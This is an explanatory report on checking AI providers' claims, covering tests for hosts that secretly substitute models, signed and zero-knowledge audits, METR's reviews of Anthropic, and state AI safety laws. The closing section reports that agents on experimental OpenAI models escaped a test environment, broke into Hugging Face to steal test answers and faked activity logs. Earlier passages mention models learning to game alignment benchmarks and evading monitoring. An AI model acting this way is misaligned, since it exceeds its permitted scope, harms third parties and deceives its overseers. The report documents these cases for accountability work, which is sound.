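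The outputs of Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Perplexity may not have substituted another model, however, and may have been running the right weights with a setting that made the answers less random. When asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, its copy gave the same publisher and year in all three printed examples, while the reference copy's answers varied.

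Replicate's failure also shows that its hashes can correctly identify files that behave differently from the model Meta published.

### Cheaper tests

Auditing an endpoint with Gao and colleagues' method cost less than a dollar, but auditing hundreds of endpoints every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper method for services that reveal log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x" several times, requesting one token each time, and test whether the average log probabilities have changed since an earlier date.

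At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with the cheaper method would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The cheaper method was also more sensitive. It scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, against 67% for the MMD test, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues used this method to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks AI (2.2 a year per endpoint) and 11 across 71 endpoints at Chutes (0.8 a year per endpoint). The method can't show whether a company changed the weights, the system prompt or only its hardware. It also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them.

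The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removes that requirement by looking for prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two tokens. Suppose the two have exactly equal scores, so the model picks each half the time, and a small update then raises one score by 0.01. The effect depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is:

| Temperature | Chance of the favoured token before the update | Chance after the update |
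|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

When two tokens are equally likely to come next, an update too small for most users to notice makes a model sampled at a very low temperature pick one of them almost every time. If one token had been clearly ahead before the update, the model would have picked it every time both before and after, and the test would not have revealed the change.

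To find suitable prompts, Chauvin and colleagues send random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those whose answers differ. For most of the services they tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, at about a thirtieth of the cost of other methods that use only the text of the answers.

These cheap methods compare a service with its own past behavior. A hospital could use one to learn that Millrace's service had changed since the hospital tested it. But if Millrace had served the same wrong model all along, the hospital would get no warning.

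### Hosts that substitute only some answers

A dishonest host could make detection harder by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this tactic and others, such as recognising benchmark questions and sending only those to the advertised model.

The formula for the MMD shows why occasional substitution works so well. The MMD is a squared distance between the average features of two sets of answers. If a host replaces a fraction ρ of its answers, the average moves by ρ times the full distance between the two models, so

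MMD (mixed service) = ρ² × MMD (full substitution).

A host that replaces 10% of its answers therefore leaves only 1% of the signal. The tester would need far more answers to detect the signal.

Checking is also harder because honest hosts use different temperatures, system prompts and other settings. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's system prompt can cause text-based tests to report a substitution that didn't happen. It instead tests which tools a model chooses when acting as an agent, a method that distinguished all 630 pairs of models in the experiments.

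*API-TAIL* (2026) aims to detect occasional substitution while tolerating honest variation. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A change of temperature or system prompt shifts the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. In the paper's comparison, rival tests that tolerated the same honest settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. But the tester must score every answer with the advertised model, so the method suits open models best.

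*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test, which ranks a service's answer among answers from the reference model. If the service is running the reference model, its answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. Too many answers near the top or bottom suggest a difference. The researchers tried this on compressed, fine-tuned and fully replaced models, and on three public APIs.

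### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch is good evidence that the service and the reference gave different distributions of answers to those prompts, with those settings, at that time. It doesn't show what caused the difference or whether anyone meant to deceive customers. The host may have swapped or compressed the model, but it may also have added a system prompt or ignored the requested temperature.

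A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the service is worse. Gao and colleagues compared their MMD results with scores on a programming test and found only a moderate link, in which differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. In the Calder case, the hospital would learn from a mismatch that Millrace's copy behaves differently from Calder's weights, but it would still have to test the copy on drug names to find out whether the difference could hurt a patient.

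At a 1% false-alarm rate, hourly tests would produce about 88 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. Anyone monitoring continuously needs a stricter threshold and should repeat a failed test before accusing a host.

Passing the MMD test proves less than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test to compare three "shadow APIs", which claim to offer well-known companies' models, with the official services. At one shadow API, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 failed the test on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns against treating a pass as a certificate of faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

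For a closed model, outsiders usually have only the company's own service to compare against. They can use it to catch a dishonest reseller, or save its answers and look for later changes. But they can't check whether OpenAI's service, for example, runs the model described in its system card, because they have no independent copy of that model.

An outside evaluator with access before release could help detect a substitution by saving the model's answers to a set of prompts, then comparing them with the public service's answers to the same prompts after launch. The prompts would have to stay secret, or the company could recognize them and send them to the original model. The company would also need to disclose any intended differences in filters or settings, since those would otherwise look like a substitution.

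Abraham and Bucknall propose that changes like these trigger certain duties. A company would have to repeat its safety tests after a large change in capabilities or refusals, and update its documents if the model's answers to a large set of prompts drifted past a threshold. It would also have to log any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters or routing. The logging duty seems the most useful for investigators because it doesn't depend on choosing a good threshold. Abraham and Bucknall leave the exact thresholds open and acknowledge that companies might keep a model's answers stable on known prompts while its behavior changes elsewhere.

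### Terms that restrict testing

Customers may need permission to run these tests. Of the six companies whose terms Abraham and Bucknall counted as restrictive, only Cohere explicitly bans using its service for benchmarking. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Among hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", even though it discloses more about numerical precision than the other hosts do.

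The count of six probably overstates how many companies would object to an academic audit. A university that checks whether a model has changed isn't building a competing product, and a company might look foolish if it claimed otherwise. But a researcher can't be sure in advance that a company won't object, and losing access could end a study that depends on months of regular measurements.

Anthropic enforced such a clause in July 2025, when it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI was a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a hospital.

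Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The notice should come after the test, because a provider that knew who was testing could send their requests to the model it described. The bar on commercial purpose could exclude a private hospital checking a service it pays for, although such a hospital has one of the best reasons to test.

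## Checking whether the certified claims are true

Even if the hospital could confirm that it was using Calder's own weights, it would have only Calder's word for the 96% accuracy on the model card. Before relying on that figure, it would need to ask:

- Did Calder run this test on this version of the model?
- Did Calder report the result accurately?
- Does the result support the conclusion that the model is safe for summarising referral letters?

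The answers can differ. Calder might have tested the right weights and reported the score honestly, but used short letters that each named only one drug. The available methods also answer different questions:

| Method | Was this test run on this version? | Was the result reported accurately? | Does it support the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protected processor signs the result | Yes, for anyone who trusts the processor's maker | The score, but not the text around it | No |
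| The developer supplies a mathematical proof | Yes | The model's answers or the score, but not the text around them | No |
| Experts review the company's evidence | Only as far as the records show | Yes, where they see the underlying data | Yes, as a matter of judgement |
| An auditor checks compliance (Illinois, from 2028) | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not directly |
| The company follows a reporting standard | No | No, but gaps become easier to see | No, but readers can judge better |

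### A processor that signs the result

Calder may not want to give an auditor its weights. The auditor may not want to give Calder the test questions, because Calder could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to run the test without either side seeing the other's material. They use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that is designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what happens inside. The process works like this:

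1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The environment starts up from published software and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and hashes of the software.
3. Calder and the auditor check the hardware maker's signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect.
4. Calder encrypts its weights so that only the environment can open them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
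5. The environment computes hashes of the weights and the test, runs the test, and produces one overall score.
6. The hardware signs a statement linking those hashes to the score, and the environment publishes the statement in a public log.
7. When a customer later uses the model, a second environment checks that the weights have the hash in the log and stops if they don't. It then signs each answer together with the prompt and the test score.

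With the last step, the customer no longer has to trust the host to run the files it names, as they do with Replicate's content hashes. The signed record also guards against honest mistakes, such as attaching a result to the wrong version, as Anthropic did when it labelled Fable's figures "Mythos". It would have helped less with OpenAI's incorrect HealthBench scores. The hardware would have signed those too, because OpenAI did get them from the configuration it ran. But a hash of the test program could have helped show which configuration that was.

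Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. It processed 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU running the 16-bit model processed 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000, so the protected version cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is for unprotected CPUs compared with the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running a language model on CPUs, and the protection itself only about doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times on GPUs that support this kind of protection.

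These multiples are manageable for a test that a company runs once per release. A test of a million tokens would cost about $58 instead of $1.20. It would take more than six days instead of an hour and a half, but the auditor could split it across several machines. Memory is a more serious limit, because the largest models need several graphics chips at once, and the paper reports that the protected mode did not yet work across more than one.

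The scheme lets a developer get around the memory limit by compressing a model inside the environment, testing the compressed copy and then deploying the original, with the score treated as an approximation. This seems too lenient. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the compressed copy scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model 58.9%, although part of that gap came from a difference in how much text each could handle. The Calder case has the reverse problem, since the hospital used a compressed copy with the original's score. It would be safer to treat a score as evidence only about weights whose hash matches the tested model's.

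Developers could also exploit random variation in test scores. The same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on three hardware set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute these small differences to randomness in how the model picks words. A developer who could repeat the test in private and publish only the best signed result would gain a few points without forging anything. To prevent this, the log would have to include every run.

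Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype, Amazon both designed the protected environment and rented out the machine. Researchers have broken into several such environments, for example by tricking a processor about where data sits in its memory. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which maker's signature to trust. But each environment would hold the secret weights and questions, so a flaw in any one could leak both.

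### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. It convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that developers can combine such proofs with a commitment. Calder would publish a commitment to its weights. Nobody could read the weights from it, and Calder couldn't later claim to have committed to different ones. Calder would then prove that the committed weights gave certain answers to the test.

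It may seem that the only way to check a computation is to repeat it, but a simple trick for multiplication shows otherwise. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Someone claims that A × B has the rows (19, 22) and (44, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3), and works out:

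- B × r = (28, 38), so A × (B × r) = (104, 236);
- (claimed product) × r = (104, 238).

The results differ, so the claim is false (the 44 should be 43). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes about 69 billion. A false claim could pass by luck, but that becomes very unlikely if the checker chooses from a large range of numbers. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks and combine them with commitments so that the checker never sees the weights.

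*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied such proofs to test results. A developer would publish its results with a proof that included a hash of the model's weights. Customers would receive a similar proof with each answer and could compare the two hashes to confirm that they were using the tested model.

At that time, researchers could do this only for small models. Proving a single token from Llama 3 8B, a medium-sized model, took 150 seconds on one processor core, according to a preprint cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take almost 42 hours to prove. By November 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had presented a DeepSeek model converted into a form that allowed such proofs.

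The clearest cost figures for a very large model come from FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic introduced on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic built it with researchers from two universities and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve is orders of magnitude faster than earlier open-source systems on the same model.

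*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main measurements. The provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 graphics chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer's computer needs about 20 seconds to check it. Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as producing it.

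That takes far too many resources to do for every customer's request, but it is practical for a test. At these speeds, proving a test with 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip about two and a half hours. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes, and an auditor could check them in five or six hours.

| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | Llama 4 Maverick (400B), 4-bit |
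| What the evidence covers | A whole test and its score, then each later answer | One answer at a time |
| Speed | 1.84 tokens a second on four processor cores | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Overhead compared with graphics chips | About 48 times the price | 72 to 94 times the chip time |
| What readers must trust | The hardware maker | The mathematics and the checking software |

FlashProve proves which answers a model gave, but someone still has to mark them. If each question has one correct answer, anyone with the answer key can do this. If another language model marks them, as in many safety tests, the developer would also have to prove what that model answered. FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words. A long referral letter might not fit, and a test in which an agent works for hours wouldn't.

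The software could contain errors too. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only true statements. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run might not match exactly, and the team doesn't promise that they do.

If a company used the same commitment for both its tests and its service, customers could match an answer to the right safety results. None of the nine companies on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard made this possible. Anthropic has made the tool available, but demonstrated it on Meta's model rather than on Claude.

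### What METR found at Anthropic

Some companies now show their evidence to outside experts, because readers can't learn what a score means from a signature or a proof. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first of these reviews was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

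A May 2026 review by METR shows that a conclusion can be right even when the evidence for it is poor. Anthropic had concluded in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey would have been weak evidence even without this error, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

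A computer could have signed the survey results without anyone noticing either problem. METR found both problems by examining the answers and asking what they could show.

METR looked much further into Anthropic in its next big review, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's records of which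 version had produced each score. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had been able to use the companies' internal models itself, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

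METR also concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

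The public sentence was literally consistent with the estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it left out Anthropic's doubt about which side of the line it was on, which mattered because of the company's safety thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A proof about a test score would not have exposed the problem, because the problem was in how Anthropic summarised a number for the public.

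The public can't check most of METR's reasoning either. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

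Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied for the company. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

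This is a reasonable defence of keeping some technical details secret. If the danger is that companies are moving too fast, publishing instructions for moving faster would add to it. It is a weaker defence of the August wording, because "roughly two" would have given competitors hardly any more help than "not yet by a factor of 2". It is unusual for the office-holder who judges Risk Reports to answer criticism of one under their own name, since companies more often leave this to a spokesperson.

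Anthropic could reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the redacted evidence, and Calder could do the same for its sign-off record. If the material ever became public, readers could then check it against the hash.

How far to trust the reviewers also depends on how independent they are. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR discloses that AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. A reviewer that needs continued access has some reason to avoid offending the company, though METR's criticism of two Risk Reports in one year suggests that this hasn't kept it quiet.

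### What auditors in Illinois must examine

Anthropic chose to let METR in, but large developers will have no choice about the yearly audits that Illinois requires from 2028. It is the first US state to mandate them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists what the auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
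- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the developer could improve;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for implementation;
- the people who worked on the audit;
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest.

The requirement about senior staff comes closest to addressing who is accountable for a company's decisions. The word "empowers" matters because a company can easily give someone a title without the authority to delay a launch. At Anthropic, an auditor would presumably examine the Responsible Scaling Officer's powers and might ask whether the officer had ever delayed a release. At OpenAI, the auditor might have to find out whom the chief executive had designated to make decisions, which isn't stated in the company's published framework.

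The law leaves much of this to the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls", and that "such implementation" appears to mean putting the developer's safety framework into practice. An auditor could satisfy a narrow reading by confirming that an officer exists and has a job description. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes a requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards of this kind for company finances, but AI safety has no equally settled set.

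The audit also covers whether the company followed its own framework, but a company can fully comply with a weak one. The list doesn't require the auditor to repeat a safety test or identify which snapshot the company tested. Developers may stop auditors from copying documents, taking notes or removing material from the premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take the test data away will have trouble recalculating a score.

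### Standards for reporting tests

Outsiders can check some claims themselves if a company fully describes its tests. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, focuses on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers following it would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results influenced their decisions. The standard includes a three-page template.

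This would supply the detail that the Foundation Model Transparency Index found missing from many companies' test results. A standard format can also put important qualifications where readers will see them. For example, Anthropic's September card could have mentioned in its summary, instead of a few pages later, that some biological weapons scores came from an earlier snapshot.

A standard like STREAM makes a company's claims checkable, but the company could still fill in the whole template with invented figures. Specific claims are riskier to invent than vague ones, though. If a company reports that a test had 200 questions and that two named experts marked the answers, a journalist or a former employee can contradict it.

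### Whether it was the right test

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch its April 2025 GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. If OpenAI had run all its tests of the update on protected hardware, the signed results would have been genuine, but users would still have received a model that flattered them.

Calder's 96% has the same weakness. The test measured how well the model found drug names when asked for them. The hospital asked it to summarise letters, so the model also had to decide which drugs were important enough to mention. It could be excellent at finding drug names and still leave a blood thinner out of a summary, and the hospital would not learn of that risk even from a flawless proof of the 96%.

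For some dangers, even experts don't know what the right test would be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A proof would then certify a score that the model had learned to produce. Cotra also worries that people are discussing "verifying" and "auditing" before companies make claims precise enough to verify. She works at METR, but the essay gives her personal view. Ordinary abilities are becoming harder to measure too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that this is happening with the skills used in AI research.

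Proofs could make matters worse. A buyer who sees "cryptographically verified: 96%" may assume the model is safe. Developers may also prefer tests that are easy to prove, such as short questions with exact answers, over long tests that resemble real work. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would encourage this.

These are reasons to be careful about what we take a proof to show, but proofs are still useful. A signed record of the tested version would have shown at once that Llama 4 Maverick's LMArena score came from a different model than the one people could download. If reviewers don't have to establish such facts themselves, they can spend more time judging whether the test was any good.

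Schnabl and colleagues propose that an auditor and a regulator choose the test, so that the developer can't pick one that its model will pass. A hospital could go further and write its own test. It might take 300 old referral letters, have a pharmacist list the drugs that each summary must mention, and ask Millrace to run the test in a protected environment on the exact files Millrace serves. The letters would stay confidential, and the score would measure how well the model does the hospital's own task.

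If the model left out an essential drug from one letter in a hundred, a test of 300 letters would reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time. Detecting rarer failures would require more letters. If only 15 of the 300 patients took blood thinners, and the model omitted the drug for one such patient in ten, the test would miss the problem about a fifth of the time. The hospital should therefore first identify the drugs that are most dangerous to omit, then include extra letters about them.

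## What follows when a record is missing or false

If the hospital's own test showed that Calder's model missed far more drugs than its card claimed, the hospital could stop using it. Making Calder pay for the false figure would be harder. Someone with the power to sue would need evidence that Calder had broken a law covering the claim. Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's SB 53 is in force. One watchdog group has made two sets of allegations against OpenAI under that law.

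### The missing risk tiers

Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a safety framework and then comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves this purpose in California. It covers four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections;
- loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

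The framework sorts models into three tiers, numbered 1 to 3. A model in tier 2 for loss of control, for example, can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In tier 3, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of failing to follow this framework and so breaking the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the allegation on 14 September and described the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards mentioned a tier.

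Companies write these frameworks themselves. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" and that the law only makes them follow through. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through its system cards. The cards assess risk, but under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the company used to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

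As a partial defence, OpenAI could fairly argue that it never promised four tiers for every release. In the newer framework, it wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set out no tiers for manipulation, calling its approach there "exploratory", and it used the same word for most of the tiers on loss of control.

But OpenAI also wrote that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it presumably had tiers to review, and SB 53 requires the public report to summarise the results of the framework's assessments. If it didn't, it seems to have skipped a step in its own procedure. Either way, Midas has a reasonable case on at least some of the categories.

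The missing cybersecurity tier probably misled nobody. The description of tier 3 closely matches what OpenAI had already announced about Astra's hacking abilities, so a reader could work out the tier. The gap on loss of control is more serious because, according to Midas, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. The Astra card includes alignment tests, but readers can't tell which tier the results would put Astra in.

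Midas made its earlier allegation in February 2026, about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "high risk" for cybersecurity, and Midas said the company had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". The company said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model.

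OpenAI may have intended that reading all along. Still, a company's duty to follow its own framework becomes much weaker if it can settle what an ambiguous rule means in the same document that applies the rule to a new model. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company can avoid this requirement by calling the change a clarification, unless the Attorney General disagrees.

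As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced a penalty or a lawsuit over either allegation. So no court has decided whether a missing tier breaks the law, or whether a company may use the results from one framework to answer for another.

### What a violation costs

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a serious incident, or not following its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, so Midas can publicise its findings but can't sue OpenAI for the penalty.

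OpenAI would face at most $3 million if the three releases counted as three violations, or $12 million if each missing category counted separately. The statute doesn't explain how to count. Either sum is small for companies of this size. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million, the maximum for one violation, is less than 0.2% of its revenue. A finding that the company had broken a safety law might cost it more than the fine, through lost customers or harder negotiations with insurers.

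New York's penalties start in January 2027 and run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so the same three releases could cost up to $7 million there. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, the state's new oversight office can also charge a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, after a hearing, for operating without a current disclosure statement or failing to correct false information in one.

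The main penalty clauses in both states' laws apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish a basic transparency report and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. If it published nothing, it would be breaking the law but would not face the fines in those clauses, although a state might be able to act under its general consumer laws.

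### False statements and honest mistakes

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not make one about whether it follows its own framework. New York has the same rule. "Materially" excludes trivial errors, such as a wrong page number. "Misleading" can cover a statement that is literally true but leaves out something important.

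These bans apply only to statements about catastrophic risk. They would not cover Calder's false 96%, a claim about drug names in clinical letters, or the incorrect HealthBench scores that OpenAI published for Astra. Most of what a hospital would want to rely on in a model card falls outside the bans for the same reason.

An exception covers a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its model was safe, but never looked at a test showing otherwise, might fail the reasonableness condition. A sign-off record could decide such a case, because it would show which results the approver had when the company made the claim.

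The "not yet by a factor of 2" sentence in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which METR criticised as an understatement, is a borderline example. A regulator could call the sentence misleading if it mattered to catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have a good defence, since the sentence matched its best estimate and the company had shown METR the fuller version. Nobody appears to have brought a case over it.

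The New York law expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, but employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks can sue and recover legal fees if their company retaliates against them for reporting a violation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection may be one of the law's more useful provisions, because employees are much more likely than outsiders to know that a published claim is false.

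New York also added a clause under which nothing in its law prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a serious incident. The developer would still have to persuade a court, and the clause doesn't excuse a missing report. In a dispute between a developer, a host and a customer, each would probably blame another, and a developer that had signed its files would be better placed than a host with no records.

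### An investigation that began with an incident

California has taken OpenAI to court over what its models did in testing, not over a card. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local's summary of a METR report, and some faked parts of their activity logs. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test, but not to break into another company's servers.

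SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most categories in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none of these seems to have occurred. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. This category arguably applied, because faked logs look like deception and the test was about hacking.

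Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks the narrower law was a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August for a stronger version. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also help the company by hindering its competitors.

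Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate whether or not the incident met SB 53's threshold. His office opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta wanted more detail about the models' security and the risks they pose.

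Bonta sued on 16 November. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its law against public nuisances. The complaint alleges that OpenAI:

- misled the public about how safely it tested its models;
- broke its own internal policies;
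- missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped;
- has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

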